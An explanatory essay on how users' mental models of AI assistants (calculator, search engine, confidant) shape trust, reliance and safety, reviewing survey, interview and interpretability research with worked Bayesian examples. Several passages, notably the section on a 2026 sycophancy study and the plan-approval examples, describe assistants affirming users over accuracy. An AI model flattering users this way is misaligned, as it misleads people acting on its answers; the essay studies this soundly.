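# How users' mental models of an AI assistant change which of its behaviours are safe

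## What a mental model of an assistant is, and why it bears on safety

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and how it does it. People use mental models to predict what a system will do and to interpret its output. Users have quite different mental models of AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that reply in ordinary language. Some think the assistant computes correct answers, some think it looks things up like a search engine, and some see it as someone to confide in. These beliefs affect what users check, act on and disclose, so a reply that is harmless to one user can harm another.

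Suppose three people each tell an assistant that they plan to leave their job in March and live on savings until they find another. Each gets the reply "Yes, that plan looks sound." The first thinks of the assistant as a calculator. She assumes it has worked through her figures, so she hands in her notice without redoing the budget. The second thinks of it as a search engine and assumes that published advice supports the plan. He looks for that advice, finds that most of what he reads recommends more savings than he has, and postpones leaving. The third thinks of it as a friend. She had meant to talk the plan over with her sister and now feels that she has already had that conversation.

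Only the second user checked anything, and he did so because he mistakenly believed the reply came from a page. Another user with the same belief might have taken the source for granted and never looked.

### Mental models and folk theories

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide decisions. A model can predict well without resembling what it represents. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) reports that Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the sea or the moon.

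Craik thought that reasoning itself ran on verbal rules, not on models. More than 25 years later, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird helped to develop a separate theory of mental models, which began as an account of how people understand what they are told and later covered reasoning as well. In this theory, people who follow a description construct a model of the situation and draw conclusions from it. Their quick, intuitive models include only what is true in each possibility, which leads to confident mistakes. For example, suppose people are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. When they are then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most conclude that she is looking at the TV. This does not follow, because the statement about Mark may be the true one, in which case Jane could be kneeling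 by the fire without looking at the TV.

The psychologist Donald Norman applied the idea to devices in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the opening chapter of the 1983 collection *Mental Models*, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens. He wrote that people form these models by using a system, and that the models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)" so long as they work. He found that the models were incomplete and unstable, and that people confused similar devices with one another. When he watched experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud over arithmetic problems, they pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need clearing. One woman would not use the memory at all because she was afraid of wiping it.

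The people who used calculators doubted the machine, or their own understanding of it, and made up routines to protect themselves. Someone who treats an assistant as a calculator may expect exact answers but have none of these routines.

Norman also gave a notation that guards against the common mistake of confusing a user's mental model with someone else's idea of it. For a system *t*, C(*t*) is the designer's accurate account of the system, M(*t*) is the user's mental model of it, and C(M(*t*)) is a researcher's model of that mental model. Developers who say they know what their users think are always working from C(M(*t*)), and Norman held that the only way to get a good one is to observe users.

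A folk theory is a looser, informal explanation of how a technology works, which lay users hold and often share. The standard example comes from a 1986 study of what people believed about home thermostats, which Quartz cites in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works*. Under the "feedback theory", a thermostat turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Under the "valve theory", it works like a tap, so a higher setting brings heat faster. A person who holds the valve theory and comes home to a cold house turns the dial far past the temperature she wants, but the room warms no sooner and then overheats.

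Social media researchers adopted the term "folk theory" because the ranking of posts is hidden from the people it affects. Interviews with 40 Facebook users for *First I "like" it, then I hide it* revealed ten folk theories of how the site chooses what to show. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram and found that most of their theories combined several sources of information, some from outside the platform. They describe mental models as closely related to folk theories, but more mechanical and closer to a blueprint. They judge a folk theory by whether it helps the person who holds it get what they want. A false theory can pass that test for a long time, just as someone who wrongly thinks a thermostat works like a valve can still heat their house.

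### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

A novice may believe that a computer keeps what she typed once she presses "save". This belief involves no knowledge of disks or memory, but it is enough to predict that she will lose her work if she switches the computer off too early, as *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) points out. Human-computer interaction researchers call this a functional mental model, meaning that the person knows how to use the system. A structural mental model adds an understanding of how and why the system works, which helps when something unexpected happens.

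Use alone does not seem to turn the first kind into the second. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a music recommender to use for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in operating it, and half had a further 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar. That half scored higher on a test of understanding at both the start and the end, and neither group's score changed significantly in between. But the confidence of the people without the explanation rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, close to the 5.3 of those who had received it, even though they still understood less.

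Kulesza and colleagues note that repeated use does teach people how some systems behave, such as gesture-recognition software. But users can easily see when a gesture recogniser fails, whereas an assistant's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. An assistant is therefore more like the music recommender, and a user's long experience with it is weak evidence that her idea of it is correct.

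Explaining how an assistant works may not help users catch its mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. One group first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers expected the second group to catch more mistakes, as a pilot with eight people had suggested. In the full study, the second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but handed in letters with more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much and relied on it more. The study was small and the errors were staged, so it is only tentative evidence that people can understand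 how a system works without knowing when to check it.

### Trust and reliance

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of research on automated systems, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes trust from reliance, which are easily confused. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system gives you. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but doesn't determine whether they will. For example, a questionnaire about trust would not predict that a user who distrusts an assistant may still paste in its answer because the deadline is in ten minutes.

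Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add two refinements that suit assistants well. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in reliability barely lowers the user's trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. An assistant may be excellent at summarising a contract and poor at recalling a court case, and a user who trusts it equally for both will misjudge at least one of them.

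Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and they attributed disuse largely to false alarms. For an assistant, misuse means accepting wrong output, and disuse means rejecting correct output.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 is an example of over-reliance with no AI involved. The *Safety Recommendation* (1997) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading instead of satellite signals. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted 17 miles off its track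 and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had good functional models of the equipment. They knew its basic operation but, except perhaps for the navigator, seem not to have known about the dead-reckoning mode. When a buoy appeared on the radar roughly where the chief officer expected one, he did not confirm it by eye, because the console display indicated that he didn't need to. It was probably a different buoy. In Lee and See's terms, the officers' trust lacked specificity in time, because it did not fall when the machine's capability did. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance, their training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs. A wrong mental model was one cause among several, as is probably usual.

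### Dennett's stances and the pull of the social

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways people think about complicated things, which he called stances. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the language models on which assistants run. Someone taking the physical stance explains behaviour by its causes, and would say that a computation over billions of learned numbers produced the reply about leaving the job. Someone taking the design stance explains behaviour by what the thing is for, and would say that a product for answering questions has answered one. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and aims, and would say that the assistant thinks well of the plan and wants things to turn out all right.

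Users who see an assistant as a calculator and those who see it as a search engine both take the design stance, but they differ on what the product is for. Users who see it as a confidant take the intentional stance, which is useful because assuming that the assistant is trying to be helpful predicts much of what it will write. But a user can go wrong when she draws further predictions from this stance, such as that the assistant would have spoken up if it were worried about her.

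People readily slip into the intentional stance. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what a person typed and turning them into questions. He later wrote that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, although she had watched him build it and knew it was a program. That is an anecdote, but in the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass gathered experimental evidence that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people. Lee and See report one line of this work, in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users and software that wrote "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. A user can sincerely say "it's only software" and still respond to it socially, so what people say they believe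 is an imperfect guide to the mental model they act on.

People who take the intentional stance towards an assistant also trust it for different reasons. Lee and See distinguish trust in a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it does it) and its purpose (why it exists and whether it is on your side). Between people, trust based on the other's motives is less fragile than trust based only on a record of reliability. If that carries over to assistants, an error that would put off someone who treats the assistant as a calculator might not reduce the trust of someone who treats it as a confidant.

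### What the user believes and how the user is placed

The woman who took the assistant for a calculator and quit her job will probably come to no harm if she has two years' savings and a partner with a salary. If she has debts and a child, the same mistake about the same reply could be ruinous. The two cases differ in her circumstances, meaning facts about her such as illness, debt or age, and not in what she believes about the assistant. Conversely, a person in serious debt who knows exactly how unreliable the assistant is may check everything and come to no harm.

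Both things change what is safe, and it is easy to study only one. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a trip with what they took to be an AI agent. The agent was really a person, who did not know how the experimenters had described it to each participant. Some descriptions suggested high competence, like a shrewd executive, and some low, like a toddler. The agent performed at the same level throughout, yet participants rated it more usable, and were readier to adopt it, when the description suggested lower competence. That is good evidence that belief alone changes how people receive identical behaviour. But every participant planned the same imaginary trip from Montreal, and nobody's own money or holiday was at stake.

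Chen and colleagues likewise varied only belief. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a second study, with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair by spreading illness and debt evenly across the groups, but this also means that the average difference between groups cannot show whether the companion video would do more harm to someone who is ill. A test that asked an assistant the same question on behalf of a healthy user and a sick one would take illness into account, but it would not show what either user took the answer to be.

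The calculator, the search engine and the confidant are simplifications. They leave out, for instance, people who regard language models as suspicious actors, a view that Rismani and colleagues cite from earlier research. They also don't sort users into three separate groups, because one person can hold several models of a system at once, according to the report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, and may use a different one when recovering from an error than in routine use. A woman who has the assistant add up her spending at lunchtime may confide in it about her manager at midnight, and "that plan looks sound" would then mean something different to her.

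## Finding out what users take the assistant to be

A developer can ask a sample of users what they take its assistant to be, or have the assistant infer what a particular user expects from what she types. Asking a sample shows how common each belief is, and so which beliefs the developer has to plan for. It doesn't show which belief the sender of a particular message holds, and an assistant would need to know that to treat users differently according to their mental models.

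### Surveys

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI chatbot does when someone asks it a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of their published data, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

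Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct account and 44% choosing the database. This fits the earlier finding that five days with a music recommender did not teach people how it worked. The public has a poor structural model of chatbots but a fair functional one, since 86% of the whole sample said that chatbots write and answer questions with text.

The 45% doesn't measure how many people hold the search-engine model. None of the four answers described the chatbot as working out a result, as a calculator does, so people who think that had to choose something else. The question was also only about how the chatbot works, and someone who thinks its answers come from a database may still confide in it every night. Many assistants can now search the web before they reply, too, so some of the people who chose the database may have been loosely describing a web search they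 had seen.

The survey also asked about "hallucination", the usual term for an AI making things up. About half of the sample (51%) understood it, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Chatbot users were less likely than non-users to know the meaning (49% against 52%), but the margin of error was 3.2 points even for the full sample, so the difference may be due to chance.

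*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who think the assistant looks up answers in a database will trust those answers more than they should. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures linking what people believe to whether they check the answers.

### Metaphors

A survey with a fixed list of answers can only find beliefs its writers thought of. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided this by asking people to give the best metaphor for how AI works, in their own words, and to explain why they chose it. They recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of 12 months, and the sample matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. After discarding unusable replies, including 276 that read as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors.

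The researchers sorted the metaphors partly by machine and partly by hand. A language model turned each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar lists. A clustering program then put about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers merged groups that seemed to express the same idea, such as one about stringing ideas together and one about a chef combining ingredients, until they had 20. Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to the group it most resembled, if it was similar enough, which left about a tenth of all the metaphors ungrouped.

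The table below matches the larger groups, and a few smaller ones, to the three simplified models. The matches are approximate, and the researchers did not make them.

| Simplified model | Metaphor groups, with their share of all metaphors |
|---|---|
| Calculator | Tool (10%), computer (7%) |
| Search engine | Search engine (9%), library (5%) |
| Confidant | Friend (2%) |
| None of the three | Brain (10%), assistant (8%), robot (8%), genie (4%), mirror (4%), child (4%), teacher (3%), god (1%), thief (0.5%) |

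The three models cover only about a third of what people said, even on this generous reading, which counts hammers and Swiss Army knives along with calculators as "tools" and treats every friend as a confidant. One respondent described a "genius friend" who could answer almost anything but had no great emotional capacity, which is closer to a reference book than a confidant.

Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. For human-likeness, they replaced "AI" in the sentence with a blank and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fill it. The score is

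*A* = log( *P*(he or she) / *P*(it) )

and a metaphor counts as human-like if *A* is above zero. "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts. For warmth and competence, they measured how close a metaphor's numbers lay to those of words that people associate with each quality. These scores are rough for any one person. "It grinds my gears" came out as warm. Averaged over a thousand people a month they are more informative, and they showed human-like metaphors becoming 34% more common over the period and warmth rising by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Friends, teachers and assistants became more frequent, and computers and search engines less so.

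These perceptions are somewhat related to trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much a person used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI. Adding the group a person's metaphor belonged to raised this to about 15%, and adding the three scores raised it to 21%. The figures for willingness to adopt AI were similar. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so a developer who knew a user's metaphor would still know fairly little about how much that user trusts AI. The study measured attitudes and intentions, not reliance, and because it questioned each person only once, it cannot show which of the two, metaphor or trust, causes the other.

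The method also misses a lot. The question was about "AI" in general, so some people were probably thinking of the Terminator, which several mentioned, rather than anything they had used. Each person gave only one metaphor, so the answers can't show whether someone thinks of an assistant differently at different times. The data end in August 2024, before many of today's users had started using assistants.

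### Interviews and focus groups

Interviews let researchers ask people what they mean, which they can't do when all they have is a metaphor of a sentence or two. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States about where their information goes when they use a chatbot connected to other services. Each participant used scripted prompts and a made-up identity to book a hotel in New York, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT. They stopped just before submitting the booking and drew a diagram of what they thought had happened to their details, thinking aloud as they drew.

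The researchers found four mental models, which they named after the part the chatbot plays:

- Key player: the chatbot actively handles the booking, collecting the user's details and passing them to its parent company. Four people saw Gemini this way.
- Medium: the chatbot is only a window onto the parent company, which does the work. Four people saw Gemini this way.
- Representation: the chatbot and the parent company are the same thing. Four people saw Gemini this way.
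- Agent: the chatbot deals directly with the booking service, and the parent company does not appear at all. Nine people saw Gemini this way, and all 21 saw ChatGPT this way.

That last result matters for what people disclose. No participant's diagram of ChatGPT showed OpenAI, the company that runs it, receiving the data. Participants were generally less concerned about ChatGPT than about Gemini, seemingly because they had Google in mind when they thought about Gemini.

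Knowing a participant's mental model was not enough for a developer to predict what they would do, though. Two participants regarded Gemini and Google as one thing. One refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's privacy record. The other was not very concerned about doing so because Google was a company she already knew.

The four models describe who else is involved in a conversation with a chatbot, not how the chatbot arrives at an answer or whether the answer is likely to be right, so they do not correspond to the calculator, the search engine or the confidant. A sample of 21 can show that a belief exists and how it looks to the people who hold it, but not how common it is. The task was also artificial, because no participant risked their own credit card.

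Focus groups, unlike private interviews, show people explaining a system to one another. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used them to study folk theories of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what it is like, and what people can expect of it. Participants formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from trying chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then influenced how people used chatbots.

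The first of those routes deserves some attention from developers, because they choose the terms. A person who hears "machine learning" may reasonably conclude that the assistant learns from her as she types, just as a fifth of the people in the Searchlight survey took "hallucination" to mean images in a mind. In a focus group, once a confident participant has offered a theory, the others may adopt it, and the researcher cannot easily tell what they would have said alone.

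### One person, several models

Twelve of the 21 people who booked hotels held one mental model of Gemini and a different one of ChatGPT within about an hour. People can also hold different mental models of a single product. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university, all but one of whom used language models. They found that 28 students described the language model as an appliance and 25 treated it as a person, including 20 who did both.

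One doctoral student called the model "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities" and said it could not be trusted. In the same interview, the student described saying please and thank you to it and feeling that they had to respect it. A survey that made the student describe the model as either a machine or a person would have captured only one of these attitudes.

Another student compared ChatGPT to statistics software and to a calculator. The student was not a native English speaker, had used ChatGPT to write academic English, and made the comparison to persuade sceptical examiners that this was legitimate. A metaphor study would probably have put the answer in the "tool" group, even though the student was not predicting that ChatGPT would get things right. People may describe an assistant differently depending on whom they are talking to, which is a problem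 for every method that relies on asking them.

Viana and colleagues counted who used both kinds of language in an hour's conversation. They conclude that users switch between the two views on purpose, to keep using a tool whose faults they know. The count does not establish that the switching was deliberate, and some of the 20 may not have noticed that they were doing it.

Trust also varies by task. The researchers' codebook, the list of labels they applied to the transcripts, has one for people who trust a model with coding, brainstorming or personal advice but distrust it with citations or basic calculations. They do not report how many students it fitted, so it doesn't show how common such people are. The pattern still matters for safety. Suppose someone like this asks an assistant to check her budget and then asks whether she should leave her job. She will recheck the budget herself,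 but she may act on the job advice without questioning it. Asking how much she trusts the assistant overall would give an answer that was wrong for both tasks.

Heavy users show the same mixture on a larger scale. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 103 users of Replika, an app marketed as a companion. All had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month. They ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play for them, with 1 as the most important. The table gives the average rank of some of these roles.

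| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Tool | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Advisor | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Therapist | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Friend | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Partner | 14.3 | 7.0 |

The two groups mostly used the products as their makers intended, but their uses overlapped somewhat. Both groups ranked "advisor" near the top, and Replika users ranked "assistant" as high as "partner". Of the 30 participants interviewed, some used Replika for help with writing and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Average ranks can't show how many people combine the roles, because a mean rank of 7 could come from everyone ranking a role seventh or from half ranking it first and half thirteenth.

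The survey also asked about trust in the chatbot's performance and in the relationship. Replika users scored higher on trust in the relationship, at 5.7 against 4.0, but both groups scored about 4.5 on trust in performance. Seeing a chatbot as a friend therefore did not go with thinking it more accurate. This supports Lee and See's distinction between trusting what a system does and trusting its purpose. However, the participants were enthusiasts, many of them recruited from online communities devoted to their chatbot, and casual users may differ.

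Many users have no single answer to "What do you think the assistant is?", so it is more useful for developers to ask about a specific occasion, such as "What did you take the assistant to be doing when it told you the plan was sound?"

### Inferring what one user wants

If a user's mental model changes with the task, a survey she filled in last month is a poor guide to what she expects now. The alternative is to infer her mental model from the conversation. A language model's replies already depend on what it has inferred about the user, and researchers first tried to make these inferences visible. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg explored the idea of a dashboard for this in 2023, and in 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built one called TalkTuner, which showed users a chatbot's internal representation of them and let them change it.

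Most of this early work was about demographic facts such as age and gender, which are circumstances and not beliefs about the assistant.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what language models assume users want, rather than who they assume users are. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or affirm the user even when this makes it less accurate or candid. The researchers suspected that models do this because they treat users as wanting reassurance when many want information. Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, gets a model to state what it takes the user to want. They use "assumptions" as shorthand, without claiming that a model believes anything.

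The method prompts the model to give, before it replies, its three most likely descriptions of the user and a probability for each. In one test message, a man who parks in supermarket spaces reserved for expectant mothers asked whether this was so bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that he was annoyed by the reserved spaces, 0.3 that he was seeking justification for something he knew might be wrong, and 0.2 that he was rebelling against social norms. Across three collections of messages about personal problems, the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation". In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the descriptions were mostly about creative writing.

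Free descriptions are hard to compare, so the next step asks for scores. The model rates the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions and explains each rating. Five of the dimensions come from psychological research on the kinds of support people look for:

- emotional support
- companionship
- a sense of belonging
- information and guidance
- practical help.

The researchers added four that they thought would bear on sycophancy:

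- whether the user is seeking validation
- whether the user is right
- whether the user knows more about the situation than the model
- whether the user wants an objective view.

To check the models' scores, the researchers had three people rate 90 of the messages on the same nine dimensions. They measured agreement by AUC, the chance that a message people rated high gets a higher score from the model than one they rated low. Guessing would give 0.5. The largest models averaged about 0.72 over the nine dimensions and about 0.9 for emotional support. A need for comfort evidently shows more clearly in how people write than other wants do.

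The third step looks inside the model. As a language model reads a message, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each of its layers. The researchers averaged these over the message to get a single list **h**, and fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the score from it:

predicted score = **v** · **h** + *b*

Here **v** is a list of weights, one for each number in **h**, and *b* is a constant. If the formula predicts well, **v** is a direction in the model's internal space along which, say, "this user wants emotional support" increases. The researchers trained 63 probes on two of Meta's Llama models, whose internals anyone can inspect. The emotional-support probes worked best, explaining 91% of the variation in scores on the larger model, compared with an average of 64% across all nine dimensions. When the researchers added "Assume the user is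 seeking emotional support" to a message, the matching probe's output was higher than when they added the opposite instruction. The same was true of all but two of the probes.

The last step, steering, tests whether these directions affect what the model writes. While the model is composing its reply, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to its hidden states:

**h**(steered) = **h** + *α***v**

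A positive *α* strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening the assumptions about emotional needs made the replies more validating, and strengthening those about information and practical help made them less so. Reply quality, as measured by another model, fell by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy, rather than through the assumptions, reduced quality by more than half in some cases.

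Steering a model towards "this user wants an objective view" unexpectedly made its replies more hedged. The researchers suggest that opinionated replies are also more direct. A developer who tells an assistant to assume its users want objectivity might therefore get vague replies.

Exactly what the method detects is unclear. Asking a model to state its assumptions can itself make its next reply more sycophantic. Steering reliably changed what the larger Llama model stated about the user for only 17 of 27 probes. The statements are related to the internal directions, but neither can be read directly from the other. The directions may partly pick up a writing style that tends to go with a need for comfort.

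More importantly, what a user wants differs from what she takes the assistant to be. Someone who scores high on emotional support is probably treating it as something like a confidant. Someone who scores high on information may think that the assistant computes answers or that it looks them up, and none of the nine dimensions separates these two beliefs. As it stands, Verbalized Assumptions could help identify users who treat the assistant as a confidant, but it would do little to distinguish those who treat it as a calculator from those who treat it as a search engine.

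Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to eight very long transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during conversations with chatbots. On two of the three models they tried, the scores for emotional and social needs rose as the conversation went on. A detector that judged a conversation only by its opening message would miss this increase.

### What people expect from an AI

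Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the models' assumptions were wrong. They showed crowdworkers a series of questions and asked whether each one called for information, esteem support (such as validation or reassurance) or emotional support (such as empathy or comfort). One group imagined putting the question to an AI system and said what they would primarily expect. The other group said what the person asking was primarily seeking, with no mention of AI.

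Some of the questions sought reassurance, such as "This plan won't backfire, will it? I'd hate to look stupid." For these, 94% of the answers in the group with no mention of AI were esteem or emotional support, compared with 58% in the AI group. For 50 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. The groups hardly differed when the wording plainly asked for information, as in a request for the five most likely ways that a plan could fail. The researchers call the difference between the groups the expectation gap. The models gave high scores for validation-seeking, averaging above 0.72, which is much closer to how people read the questions when nobody mentioned an AI.

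Some of the 36-point gap may come from the wording, because the two groups answered different questions. One was about what you would *expect to get* and the other about what someone is *seeking*. A person who wants comfort but doesn't expect any from a machine would answer the two questions differently, even if her wishes were the same in both cases. In a further test, the researchers gave both groups the same task and changed only whether the text was described as "a message" or "a user message to an AI". People still thought that the messages to an AI called for more information and practical help, so the gap is probably real.

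Even in the AI group, most answers to the reassurance-seeking questions were esteem or emotional support. An assistant that switched to assuming everybody wants information would therefore be wrong about those questions more often than one that assumed everybody wants comfort. The gap shows that people who use the same words can want different things, and that this variation is greater when they are talking to an AI. The crowdworkers were also imagining that they had asked questions someone else wrote. Nobody has yet shown the models' assumptions to the people who sent the messages and asked whether they were right, which the researchers propose as a next step.

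Cheng and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because language models learn from conversations between people, in which "I didn't mess that up, did I?" is usually a request for comfort. That explanation is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it. Later training, in which people or other models rate an assistant's replies, could have the same effect.

### How often a detector would be right

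Suppose 5% of conversations are confidant use, and a developer builds a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so most of the conversations it flagged would not be confidant use.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidant use | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other use | 95 | 855 | 950 |
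| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right, which is about 30%. The other 95 fall on people who were treating the assistant as something else. This happens because other uses are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the confidant conversations. If *p* is the share of conversations that are confidant use, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then

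share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Reducing false flags would help more than catching more confidant conversations. If the detector caught every confidant conversation but still wrongly flagged 10% of the others, only 34% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, 81% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags also depends on how common confidant use is. On a companion app where half of all conversations are confidant use, 89% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

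The 80% and 10% are invented, but they are not pessimistic. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9, about what the largest models achieved for emotional support, corresponds to catching roughly 70% of cases at the same 10% rate of wrong flags. At 0.72, the average over all nine dimensions, a detector would catch about a third of the cases, and only one flag in seven would be right. Those AUCs come from 90 messages and measure how well the models matched what three strangers thought the sender wanted.

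A detector whose flags are right 30% of the time may be good enough if the assistant responds to a flag only by adding a sentence that would harm no one. If it withholds an answer or changes its whole manner, 95 mistaken flags in 1,000 conversations are probably too many. The developer also can't tell the 10 confidant conversations that the detector misses from the 855 that it was right to leave alone.

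## How the same answer can be safe for one user and unsafe for another

A reply does harm through what the user concludes from it and then does, and her conclusion depends on how she thinks the assistant produced the reply. A user who thinks the assistant approves only good plans will take its approval as proof that her plan is good, while a user who thinks it approves any plan will give its approval no weight.

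Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is the formula already used for a detector's flags, with a yes in place of a flag. Let *p* be how likely she thought it was, before asking, that her plan was sound. Let *a* be the share of sound plans to which she thinks the assistant says yes, and *b* the share of unsound plans to which she thinks it does. After a yes, her belief that the plan is sound becomes

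*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

Both *a* and *b* come from her mental model. The assistant's real rates are not in the formula, so they affect what happens to her but not what she believes.

### One yes, three readers

Suppose half of the plans people bring to an assistant are sound, and everyone knows this. The assistant says yes to 95% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones, so a yes should raise a reader's belief that a plan is sound only from 50% to 54%. Acting on a sound plan gains $4,000 and acting on an unsound one loses $10,000, so acting pays on average only if the chance that the plan is sound is above 10,000 / 14,000, or about 71%. These figures and the readers' assumptions in the table are illustrative.

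| Reader | Thinks it says yes to sound plans | Thinks it says yes to unsound plans | Belief after a yes | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 95% | 5% | 95% | Yes |
| Search engine | 90% | 60% | 60% | No |
| Confidant | 95% | 90% | 51% | No |

The reader who sees the assistant as a search engine assumes it would support 60% of unsound plans, because some published advice supports many bad plans. The reader who sees it as a confidant assumes 90%, because she expects support whatever she proposes.

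Only the user who treats the assistant like a calculator acts on its yes. That yes has a 54% chance of being correct, so she loses about 2,400 on average each time she acts. The other two users are right not to act, although neither has an accurate idea of the assistant.

Suppose the developer then improves the assistant so that it says yes to only 5% of unsound plans, and no user notices. The calculator reader's belief is now correct, and she gains about 3,300 on average when she acts on a yes. The other two still don't act on a yes, so each misses out on that average gain. Their caution was reasonable before the update, but they now rely on the assistant too little.

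The calculator reader can benefit from the assistant's advice even if it is less reliable than she thinks. If a plan has a 50% chance of being sound before she asks, she won't lose on average by acting on a yes as long as the assistant says yes to sound plans at least 2.5 times as often as to unsound ones. For example, an assistant that says yes to 95% of sound plans could say yes to as many as 38% of unsound ones.

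The three labels don't determine the rates a user assumes, either. A woman who confides in the assistant may believe that a friend would have warned her off a bad plan, and so assume that it says yes to 95% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. She then puts the chance that her plan is good at 76%, and acts. For this purpose, the most useful question for users is how often they think the assistant would say yes to a bad plan.

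A user's circumstances matter because they change the gains and losses. If an unsound plan cost only 2,000, acting would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the plan was sound exceeded 33%. Everyone would then act without asking, and the calculator reader's mistake would cost her nothing.

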